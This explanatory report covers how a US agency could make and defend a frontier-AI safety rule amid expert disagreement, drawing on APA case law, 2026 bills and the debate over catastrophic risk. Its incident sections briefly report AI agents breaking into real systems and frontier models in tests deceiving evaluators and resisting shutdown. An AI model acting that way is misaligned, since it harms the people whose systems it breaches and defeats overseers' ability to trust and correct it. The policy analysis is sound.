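# How a US agency may choose between conflicting experts on AI risk

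## How a federal AI safety rule would be made and reviewed

Federal agencies write most of the binding safety rules in the United States, from crash standards for cars to limits on air pollution. Congress passes a statute that gives an agency a task and some power, the agency writes the detailed rule, and a company harmed by the rule can ask a federal court to strike it down. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs both how agencies write rules and how rules are challenged in court. An agency can make a rule before experts agree, but it must consider the evidence and objections and explain its choice. This matters for artificial intelligence because some of the field's most decorated researchers think the most capable systems could kill large numbers of people, while others think the idea is close to science fiction.

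In a hypothetical case, an office in the Department of Commerce proposes a rule for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which bills usually define by the computing power used to train them. Developers would have to test each model for dangerous capabilities and hold back any that failed. An AI-risk skeptic, meaning an expert who disputes that advanced AI poses the catastrophic danger claimed, files a comment calling the danger fiction. The skeptic has won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The office issues the rule anyway. A developer sues and opens its brief with the skeptic's comment. The judge, who probably knows no machine learning, has to decide whether the office dealt reasonably with the comment and everything else in front of it, not whether the skeptic is right.

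### From proposal to final rule

The office needs a statute first, because an agency has only the powers that Congress has given it. If it has one, it would usually follow the notice-and-comment procedure in section 553 of title 5 of the US Code. The office publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, citing its legal authority and giving either the text of the rule or a description of the issues. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, hears a large share of the suits against agencies. Since Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus (1973), it has also expected agencies to disclose the technical studies behind a proposal early enough for people to criticize them. For an AI rule, those would be test results, incident reports and whatever estimates of the danger the office relied on.

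Anyone may then file written data, views or arguments. Commenters need no credentials, and nobody cross-examines them. Section 553 sets no minimum comment period, though Executive Order 12866, the 1993 order on White House review of major rules, recommends at least 60 days in most cases. The laureate's letter arrives along with trade association briefs, academic papers and perhaps thousands of form letters. The office must answer only significant comments, meaning those that give a basis for their claims and that, if right, would cast doubt on the rule or call for a change in it. Two pages on why present models cannot carry out long plans would be harder to dismiss than the single word "fiction", whoever signed it.

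The office finishes by publishing the final rule with the "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose that section 553 requires. In practice, these statements have been long for decades. For a contested rule they can run to hundreds of pages, because agencies generally respond to comments there or in a companion document, and because the agency's lawyers know that a judge may read every line. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later. An agency may skip notice and comment for good cause, such as a real emergency, and it doesn't need either for non-binding guidance.

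### The record, the lawsuit and the reasons

The court will decide the developer's suit from the administrative record, the documents the agency had when it made its decision, without a trial where experts testify for each side. In Camp v. Pitts (1973), the Supreme Court held that courts should review an agency's decision on the existing record, not on a new one made in court. With narrow exceptions, the developer therefore cannot call the laureate as a witness, and the office cannot fill gaps in the record with a study it commissioned after the developer sued. Excluding later evidence is awkward in a field where models change every few months.

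The developer can still raise the laureate's objection in court, since the D.C. Circuit will generally consider an objection if any commenter raised it with the agency. The laureate may be unable to sue, because a plaintiff needs a concrete injury and disagreeing with a rule is not one.

The court then applies arbitrary-and-capricious review, which takes its name from section 706(2)(A) of title 5. The standard account of that test comes from a case about seatbelts, Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm (1983). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had ordered carmakers to fit airbags or automatic belts, and in 1981, under a new president, it dropped the order. Its reason was that carmakers planned to comply almost entirely with belts that drivers could detach, so the order might save few lives. The Supreme Court found the decision arbitrary. The agency had not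 discussed the obvious alternative of requiring airbags, and a narrower majority thought it had also been too quick to dismiss evidence that detachable belts would get more people to buckle up. The opinion lists four ways in which an agency can fail:

- It relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.
- It entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem.
- It gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence before it.
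- It gave an explanation so implausible that neither a difference in view nor agency expertise could account for it.

In the imagined case, the developer would rely on the second and third grounds. If the office never discussed whether current models can do the things the rule guards against, it skipped an important aspect of the problem. If its own tests came back negative and it wrote that they confirmed the danger, its explanation runs counter to the evidence. The fourth ground looks much less promising, because a dispute among leading researchers is plainly a difference in view, and Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council (1989) lets an agency rely on its own qualified experts when specialists conflict. The first ground would come up if the office had used a safety statute for another purpose, such as shielding American firms from foreign competitors.

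A court can uphold the office's rule only on the reasons the office gave when it issued the rule. SEC v. Chenery (1943) concerned managers who had bought preferred stock in their own utility holding company while it was reorganizing. The Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them convert that stock on the same terms as other holders, citing court decisions on the duties of managers. The Supreme Court thought those decisions did not support the refusal, and it would not uphold the refusal on different grounds that the Commission's lawyers offered in court. The Commission then reached the same result again, this time relying on its own experience with reorganizations, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

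So if the office dismisses the laureate's view in one line, ten excellent pages of rebuttal in the government's brief a year later do not help. The court will probably remand the decision, which means sending it back for better reasons or a new decision, and may or may not cancel the rule in the meantime. The office may well reach the same decision again, as the Commission did, but a delay of a year or two is long for a rule about AI.

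### Who decides what the statute means

Courts treat the office's reading of a statute differently from its view of the facts and its judgment about policy, and more so since Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024). For forty years, under Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council (1984), judges had deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, meaning they accepted it even when they might have read the statute differently. The Supreme Court ended that practice in Loper Bright, a suit by herring fishing companies over having to pay for observers that a federal rule put on their boats. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find the agency's view persuasive.

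Loper Bright, sometimes described as the end of deference to agency expertise, still leaves room for deference in a dispute about whether AI models are dangerous. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that section 706 itself calls for deferential review of an agency's factual findings and policy choices. He also accepted that Congress can give an agency discretion, for instance by telling it to set "reasonable" limits, in which case a court checks that the agency stayed within its discretion and made reasoned decisions. The developer's best use of the case would be to argue that the risk the office describes is not the kind the statute covers, which would make the dispute about the statute's meaning rather than the evidence.

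### What exists in December 2026

None of these procedures is yet in use for frontier AI, because Congress has passed no binding safety statute for it. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, reported that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. On 29 September, top AI executives signed an accord on frontier model safety with President Trump, who had called AI safety warnings a "hoax" earlier that month. An agency whose leaders share that view might side with the laureate, and a court would then ask the same questions about its treatment of the other experts.

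Federal reviews of new frontier models are, on paper, voluntary. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes how President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 set them up, and Mills's *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (2026) reports that the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing before release. The government did not publish the resulting testing framework, so no public comment record exists. There is probably no basis for a lawsuit either, because courts review final agency action, roughly a decision that fixes somebody's rights or duties, and an invitation to take part in testing does not do that. An office that later wanted to turn the framework into a binding rule could not treat the unpublished work as settled. It would have to put the tests into a new record and let the laureate challenge them.

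In practice, the distinction between voluntary and mandatory has become less clear. Hashim, Irwin and Ford write in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize what the administration already does. They also report that a White House body, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

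Three bills would give a federal AI safety rule a statutory basis. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, an evaluation regime for advanced AI and a government power to block dangerous models. But in its policy framework from earlier in 2026, the White House told Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI, according to IAPP's *A view from DC a bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*.

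The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three bills. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed it pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Trahan has since issued a revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined. Hashim and colleagues call the revision the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. The revision also leaves stronger state laws in place, whereas the July text would have barred states from putting new duties on developers in the areas it covered.

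The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, goes furthest. In an outline published on 19 November, the sponsors promised civil penalties and emergency powers against dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The discussion draft they released about two weeks later would put government evaluators inside AI companies and hold models to government standards. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Most of this would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues regard as the draft's biggest problem. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December,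 would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

The three measures would depend on the disputed science to different degrees. An office could defend a duty to publish a safety plan even if it thought the danger quite uncertain, because the duty costs a large company little. To cap the growth of capabilities or refuse to license a finished model, the office would have to explain why the danger justifies a very large cost, and the laureate's comment is directly relevant to that explanation.

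### The July text of the FRONTIER Act

Section 3(a) of the July version of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires every regulation under the bill to follow section 553, so all the steps and exceptions above would apply. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules. Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes this power as "narrow notice-and-comment rulemaking authority" in its *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*.

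Within 180 days of the bill's enactment, the Under Secretary would have to issue three sets of rules. The first would set minimum requirements for the documents in which large developers explain how they manage catastrophic risk. The second would cover the licensing of independent verification organizations, outside bodies that would assess the very largest developers, and would include procedures for expert panels to advise on licenses. The third would define when a change to a model or to a developer's safety framework is big enough to trigger new duties. Executive Order 12866 gives the White House up to 90 days to review a significant proposal and up to 90 more for the final version. With 60 days for comments, the total is 240 days, not counting the time needed to draft the proposal and read the comments. The White House could move faster, or the office could shorten the comment period.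 Agencies also often miss such deadlines, and the usual consequence is a lawsuit to force a date. But an office that tried to meet the 180-day deadline would be tempted to save time on the response to comments, which is the document a judge would read to see how the office had dealt with the laureate's views. Courts have been reluctant to accept a deadline by itself as good cause for skipping comments altogether.

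The Under Secretary could also raise, but not lower, the thresholds that determine which models and companies the bill covers. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer has had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. An office run by skeptics would probably use this power first. It would have to set the thresholds at the level best calculated to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and to leave out the rest. The significant comments would then come from concerned experts, who hold that advanced AI poses a serious catastrophic danger, and the office would have to answer them.

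Much of the best evidence might not be public. Under the July text, the Under Secretary would have to restrict access to incident reports, and the verification organizations' assessments would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, although developers would have to publish redacted copies. Basing a rule on the confidential material would conflict with the D.C. Circuit's requirement that commenters see the technical basis of a proposal. If the office left that material out, it would have a weaker response to the claim that nothing dangerous has happened.

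The bill's provisions on court review cover only emergency orders, by which the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Only the federal district court in Washington could hear a challenge, and it could set aside a final order only if the order was arbitrary and capricious or otherwise unlawful. The July text has no such clause for the rules under section 3, so the ordinary defaults for court review would apply, and they favor the challenger. A developer could usually sue in its home district. Under Corner Post v. Board of Governors (2024), the six-year limit on such suits starts when the rule first injures the plaintiff. A company that crossed the thresholds in 2034 could therefore still challenge a rule from 2027, and the court would judge the rule on the 2027 record.

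The experts' disagreement would matter most, legally, in applying the bill's two central definitions. One defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model doing one of three things: giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. After Loper Bright, a judge would decide what "foreseeable" means, including whether it covers a harm that has never occurred but that many specialists predict. If it does, whether the evidence shows such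 a harm to be foreseeable is a question of fact, on which the judge would defer to the office.

The other definition sets the benchmark for the verification organizations. Under the July text, mitigation is acceptable if it is adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into consideration the probability and the magnitude of both. In an invented example, a model is expected to bring $10 billion in benefits, and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If the chance of catastrophe is 2 percent, the expected loss is $20 billion and the developer has to reduce the risk. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $100 million and the model meets the standard without mitigation. The definition does not require this multiplication, but any sensible weighing would move in the same direction. The result therefore depends almost entirely on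 the probability of an event that has not happened, and the laureate and the concerned experts may differ on that probability by several orders of magnitude.

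## What experts dispute about AI risk

Some of the most decorated AI researchers differ by a factor of more than a thousand on the chance of an AI catastrophe for humanity. Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which reports their estimates second-hand, lists 10 to 20 percent for Hinton, 20 percent for Bengio and less than 0.01 percent for LeCun.

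A court would look for the agency's answer to each claim that mattered to its decision. "LeCun disagrees with Hinton" is too general to answer, so the agency would need to identify the specific claims in dispute. AI-risk skeptics make at least six, and few skeptics hold all of them. For example, someone can think that present models are weak and that extinction estimates are guesswork, and still want a rule about biological weapons.

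### Whether AI systems could escape human control

LeCun argues that current AI lacks the abilities it would need to take over. He told a meeting in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that an AI takeover is science fiction (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He said that outside mathematics and software development, current AI mostly reproduces existing knowledge, and that it does not understand the physical world well enough to predict what will happen next. He thinks such prediction will require a new kind of system. In an interview that Capacity reported, he called today's tools "still not very good at reasoning" and said AI researchers have a long history of expecting human-level machines too soon. LeCun's company is building the new kind of system he calls for, so he has a commercial interest in this view, as the executives he criticizes have in theirs.

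Many researchers share his doubts about the current approach. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which had 475 respondents, 76 percent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence.

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, makes a more general argument in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), in which he declined the blogger's challenge to a public debate. He thinks doom scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to humans to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. A machine could not produce a working pathogen by reasoning alone, for example, because somebody would have to do the laboratory work.

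Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that he needs no theory of intelligence. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has a good argument that progress will stop just short of human ability. He also points to the skeptics' record. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had noticed that early GPT models could not work out how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to the two already there. In a 2022 debate, Pinker doubted that larger models would fix such failures. GPT-4 fixed them, and an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

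That record is a good reason to discount a comment that only lists what today's models get wrong. It gives less reason to think that a model that excels at mathematics could also run a covert operation in the physical world, which is closer to what Pinker doubts.

LeCun's two exceptions, software and mathematics, matter here because cyberattacks and much of AI research consist of them. Many concerned experts worry most about recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system designs a better one. Many leading researchers expect enormous change because of this feedback loop, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Conitzer thinks that AI's present abilities make the loop plausible, but that nobody has a clear framework for predicting where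 it would lead. Paul Christiano, who formerly led AI safety work at CAISI's predecessor, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more cautious. It says that AI already helps with research, but that a sustained and highly autonomous process of improvement is uncertain because models still have trouble with long, complex tasks.

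An agency can test the part of the claim about what models can do now, but not the forecast about their successors. If LeCun is right, models will pass the tests in the imagined Commerce Department rule, and the rule will cost developers little more than the testing. His argument would be a much stronger objection to a rule that capped the growth of capabilities in advance.

### What the recent incidents show

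In 2026, AI agents broke into real computer systems several times, sometimes during security tests. LeCun told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about these incidents, according to Constantin (2026), in *'I think he's completely deluded'*. He said the agents did what their developers had asked, and he blamed the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, as "leaky and horribly designed". He called the incidents "totally preventable". Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, similarly concludes from an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal that the real danger is mundane. He thinks the AI companies make it worse by fixating on a coming "machine god".

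This argument is serious because it offers a simpler explanation and a cheaper remedy. If better isolation would have stopped the agent regardless of its goals, the incident is poor evidence of what those goals were.

Advocates of regulation also cite controlled tests in which frontier models deceived their evaluators and resisted shutdown, as AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) recounts. A leaky sandbox doesn't explain that behavior. Concerned experts also have a theory under which LeCun's account of the incidents is itself worrying. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, set it out in a 2014 essay, *Of Myths and Moonshine*. It holds that if a system's objective leaves out something people care about, the system will often push that thing to an extreme. This can happen without malice if the instruction is incomplete and the system is capable enough. On this theory,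 an agent that breaks into a company while doing what it was told is an example of the problem.

LeCun and Russell could therefore agree about what happened in a particular case, but they would disagree about whether good engineering can keep preventing such cases as systems become more capable. The claim that it can matters to an agency mostly when choosing a remedy. The July text of the FRONTIER Act covers cyberattacks by unsupervised models, whatever the models' goals. But if stronger containment would prevent most of the harm, the agency would need to explain why it chose to keep models off the market instead.

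### Whether AI will spread slowly enough for ordinary safeguards

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal while people stayed in control. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, building products, and getting people and organizations to adopt those products. They argue that invention can be fast, but adoption is only as fast as people change how they work. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines around it.

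Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. One of their examples is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that did much worse in practice than its maker had reported. They also cite a finding that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. If they are right, companies, insurers and regulators will have years to find and fix failures. They therefore favor resilience, meaning measures that help under many different futures, such as incident reporting and stronger defenses. In a later guide to the essay, they stressed that "normal" does not mean trivial or predictable. In Seoul, LeCun likewise said that AI advances gradually across many fields, so a superhuman system could not suddenly appear and take over.

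Concerned experts answer that these are the wrong speeds to measure. A developer can use a new model in its own research the day training ends, and a criminal group can adopt one without formal purchasing approval. Twenty-two scholars, including Hinton and Bengio, have warned that AI could compress a year of AI progress into five weeks, according to DeepTech's *AI一年进展或压缩到五周，辛顿、 Bengio等22位顶尖学者联名警告* (2026). The 2024 figures on work hours also come from a time when AI systems were much weaker than today's.

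The concerned side's scenarios can be easy to criticize. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker 2026) opens with one from *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In that scenario, an AI covers the prairies with factories and then, in mid-2030, kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Pinker notes that the forecast's most likely year was 2027, although its median estimates were somewhat later. An agency need not adopt such a scenario, because it could base a rule on the narrower point that a few people can misuse a model before most of the economy has adopted it.

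Narayanan and Kapoor accept that misuse is a problem but would put most defenses outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but an email filter can detect a suspicious link. This approach works well for phishing but probably less well for an engineered pathogen, since the defenses outside the model include vaccines that may not exist yet.

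### Whether extinction probabilities have a sound basis

Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) quotes Pinker calling such figures "moods with decimal points". Narayanan and Kapoor gave the fuller argument in a 2024 essay. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and an astronomer can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike from physics. Extinction by AI has no past cases and no accepted theory, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgment, and nobody can check whether they judge events of this kind well.

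Pinker has also objected to the way people reach these numbers. In a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complains of chains of abstract reasoning that add "one dubious assumption after another". The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith had in fact written out such a chain in a report on AI systems that seek power. He gave six steps, running from whether such systems become feasible by 2070 to whether losing control to them would be a catastrophe, and assigned each a probability given the steps before it:

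0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Writing out the steps lets critics dispute each one separately. It also shows how uncertain the estimate is, since halving any two of the six factors cuts it from about 5 percent to 1.3 percent. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

AI Impacts, which runs the best-known surveys of AI researchers, concedes in its *FAQ* that such forecasts are rough. But it argues that every policy is a bet on the future, so an official who refuses to use researchers' guesses will rely on somebody else's unstated ones. Bengio argues that precision is unnecessary, telling Fortune (2025) that even a 1 percent chance of extinction would be unacceptable. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more and calls that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies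 rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

Bengio's argument still depends on a probability of something like 1 percent, and the figure attributed to LeCun is less than a hundredth of that. Even a 0.01 percent chance of extinction implies 800,000 expected deaths in a population of eight billion, but skeptics distrust this kind of arithmetic most, because with stakes that high almost any probability above zero would justify almost any rule. Skeptics probably have the stronger argument when an agency rests its case on a single estimate of extinction.

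### Whether extinction talk distracts from present harms

*Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) argues that framing the future as either AI apocalypse or AI redemption leads people to ignore data centers and AI weapons while technology executives get rich. Some skeptics go further and suspect that the executives want strict rules because small competitors could not afford to follow them.

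Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers that experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried, and that the executives gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is a decent answer about motives, but it doesn't settle the empirical question of whether one worry crowds out another. Advocates of regulation tend to treat the worries as complementary, and AIPI lists job losses and the demands of data centers among the reasons for acting.

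An agency's answer would depend on its statute. If Congress had ordered a rule on catastrophic risk, regulating data centers would not satisfy that order. If Congress had let the agency choose its priorities, the objection would be harder to dismiss.

### Whether regulation costs more than it saves

Opponents of early rules argue that AI is already speeding up useful work such as drug discovery, and that premature rules would forfeit those gains and help China compete with the United States. In 2024, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take safety measures. She argued that holding developers liable for what other people did with their models would discourage companies from releasing models openly, and that universities and small firms depend on those releases. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed a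 letter supporting the bill as the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

The cost objection is perhaps the most useful of the six to a developer in court, because it can succeed even if the danger is real. Li's version is much stronger against requiring a license for every release than against requiring developers to publish a safety plan.

The concerned experts reply that the harm from waiting also counts. AIPI reports their view that failures manageable today would be intolerable once AI runs critical infrastructure or its own development. LeCun opposes slowing AI development, but he said in Seoul that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet. A concerned expert could accept that comparison, because regulators certify aircraft designs before airlines may fly them.

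### What skeptics of extinction accept

A person can reject extinction scenarios and still accept the finding that a statute requires. Pinker calls most of the scenarios "preposterous", yet his open letter appeared under the line "The dangers of AI are real". Robbins, reviewing the exchange in the voice of Ayn Rand, observes that Pinker and Alexander both consider AI dangerous and want the government to regulate it without banning it. Marcus, who has cataloged the failures of language models for years, told a Senate committee in 2023 that he wanted a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's before companies deployed AI widely. Korman complains only that AI companies neglect ordinary security.

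The July text of the FRONTIER Act sets a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage, which is far below extinction. Cyberattacks have come close to it without advanced AI. The NotPetya attack of 2017 did an estimated $10 billion in damage, though how much of that was property damage is debatable. Under such a definition, the main question would be how much a frontier model adds to what attackers can already do. An expert who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy may not disagree with the agency about that.

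LeCun is harder to cite in support of a finding of risk. He said in Seoul that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. If that fine-tuning is reliable, it would weaken a finding about misuse as well. An agency could test it by trying to get dangerous answers out of the models.

### What surveys of AI researchers found

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers since 2016. For its 2023 survey, it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 responded, or 15 percent. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean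 is higher because some respondents gave very high probabilities. In the journal version of the survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

Researchers who are frightened of AI may be more likely to respond. AI Impacts tried to limit this bias by paying respondents and describing the topic only as the future of AI progress. Among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median was also 5 percent. This eases the concern about bias, but it also means that part of the headline figure comes from people who had hardly considered the subject.

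According to Alexander, the 2024 round had 1,580 respondents, and more than half gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or disempowerment. He adds that 72 percent wanted AI safety research to have higher priority.

In a larger survey, a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that "our survey suggests not". The response rate was 4 percent, according to AI Impacts. The results of the two surveys may not conflict, since a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10 percent and still worry most about disinformation.

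*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a much smaller survey, but it is more useful for separating the claims because it measured agreement with particular objections. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (10 percent) responded. They rated statements on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

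| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" | 77% |
| "Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs" | 51% |
| "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" | 43% |
| "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" | 42% |
| "Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives" | 37% |
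| "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" | 35% |
| "Existing ML paradigms can produce AGI" | 27% |
| "Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time" | 17% |

AGI here means AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. Since 77% and 43% add up to 120%, at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed both that catastrophic risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them. Dividing the respondents into two camps would misclassify these people, whichever camp they were put in.

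Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew the least about AI safety concepts, while the most concerned knew slightly less about machine learning itself. Each side could cite the finding that favors it. But people who worry about a danger read more about it, so the least concerned respondents may know less about safety concepts because they are less worried, rather than the reverse. The survey had only 111 respondents, about ten of them safety researchers. Even if they were a random sample, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points. An agency that cited the survey would also need to read past the abstract, where Field writes that only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. But in the paper's table, 37 percent knew at least a little about it,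 and the other 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard of it.

Surveys like these can refute the claim that hardly anyone in the field takes the danger seriously, and can show that the disagreement is real and extends beyond a single laureate. A signed letter is weaker evidence because it doesn't show what share of experts agree. Hundreds of experts endorsed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* in 2023, but nobody knows how many read it and declined. The choice of respondents matters just as much. When researchers put a version of the AI Impacts question to the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, the median answer was around 50 percent, ten times the figure for AI researchers.

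Counting how many experts agree cannot show that the danger exists. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a majority for slowing down, but that is a policy preference and little evidence of what any model can do. The respondents are also mostly experts in building AI, which is a different skill from forecasting or from defending a power grid. And these surveys did not cover how likely a frontier model is to contribute to an incident that kills more than 50 people. On that question, an agency would learn more from a few specialists who have measured how much a model helps someone trying to make a pathogen than from a thousand computer-vision researchers' views on extinction.

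## What Marsh decided and how far courts defer today

Suppose the imagined Commerce office bases its rule on the work of a few such specialists, and the laureate says in a comment that they are wrong. The office's lawyers will quote a sentence from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989) that lets an agency side with its own experts when specialists disagree. The case concerned salmon, muddy water and a dam in southwest Oregon. The Army Corps of Engineers won largely because it had worked through the other side's evidence, which the quoted sentence does not convey.

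### The dispute over Elk Creek Dam

In 1962 Congress authorized three dams to control floods in the Rogue River basin. The Corps finished two, Lost Creek in 1977 and Applegate in 1981. The third, on Elk Creek, was to stand 238 feet high and cost about $100 million. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires an agency to publish an environmental impact statement before it undertakes a major project, and the Corps published one in 1971 and a supplement in 1980. In the supplement, the Corps forecast that the dam might at times warm the Rogue by one or two degrees Fahrenheit and make it slightly muddier. That could occasionally spoil the fishing, but the Corps expected no major effect on the number of fish. It had checked its computer model of muddiness against measurements from below Lost Creek Dam.

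Four Oregon groups, including fly-fishers and river guides, sued in October 1985, arguing that two newer documents required the Corps to supplement its study again. The first was a memorandum by two biologists at the state's Department of Fish and Wildlife, who had drawn on a draft study of Lost Creek Dam. They estimated that warming the river by one degree Celsius in January would cut the survival of young spring chinook salmon by 60 to 80 percent. They also reported that 76 percent of the fall chinook had died before spawning in 1979, and they suspected that Lost Creek Dam had contributed to the disease outbreak. The second was a set of federal soil maps from 1982, which the groups thought indicated that the new dam would muddy the water more than the Corps had forecast.

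The Corps first saw the memorandum after the groups had sued, and answered it in a formal report in January 1986. It accepted that the "biological reasoning is sound" on temperature, but nobody had validated the state's model, and the state's own scientists had since lowered their estimate to between 30 and 40 percent. The Corps also estimated how much Elk Creek Dam would warm the river, which the biologists had never done. It predicted a noticeable rise only in July, August and December, of at most 0.6 degrees Celsius, and expected the dam's benefits to young fish, such as weaker floods, to offset the warming. No similar disease outbreak had followed the closing of Applegate Dam, and the suspected organisms were absent from the water leaving Lost Creek.

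The Corps also hired two outside experts to review the state's draft study. One found "considerable statistical inaccuracies" and "undue biological speculation" in the study, though he otherwise praised it. The other liked it better but doubted that comparing the years before and after a dam could give conclusive results. The Corps did not discuss the soil maps and said only in its report that it still expected the muddiness it had forecast in 1980.

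The trial judge ruled for the Corps. In 1987 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of the West, reversed him. It thought the new information was "probably accurate" and the Corps's experts had not evaluated it carefully enough. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the Ninth Circuit on this point in May 1989. Justice John Paul Stevens called the case "a classic example of a factual dispute" that depended on technical expertise, so a judge could not settle it by estimating who was probably right.

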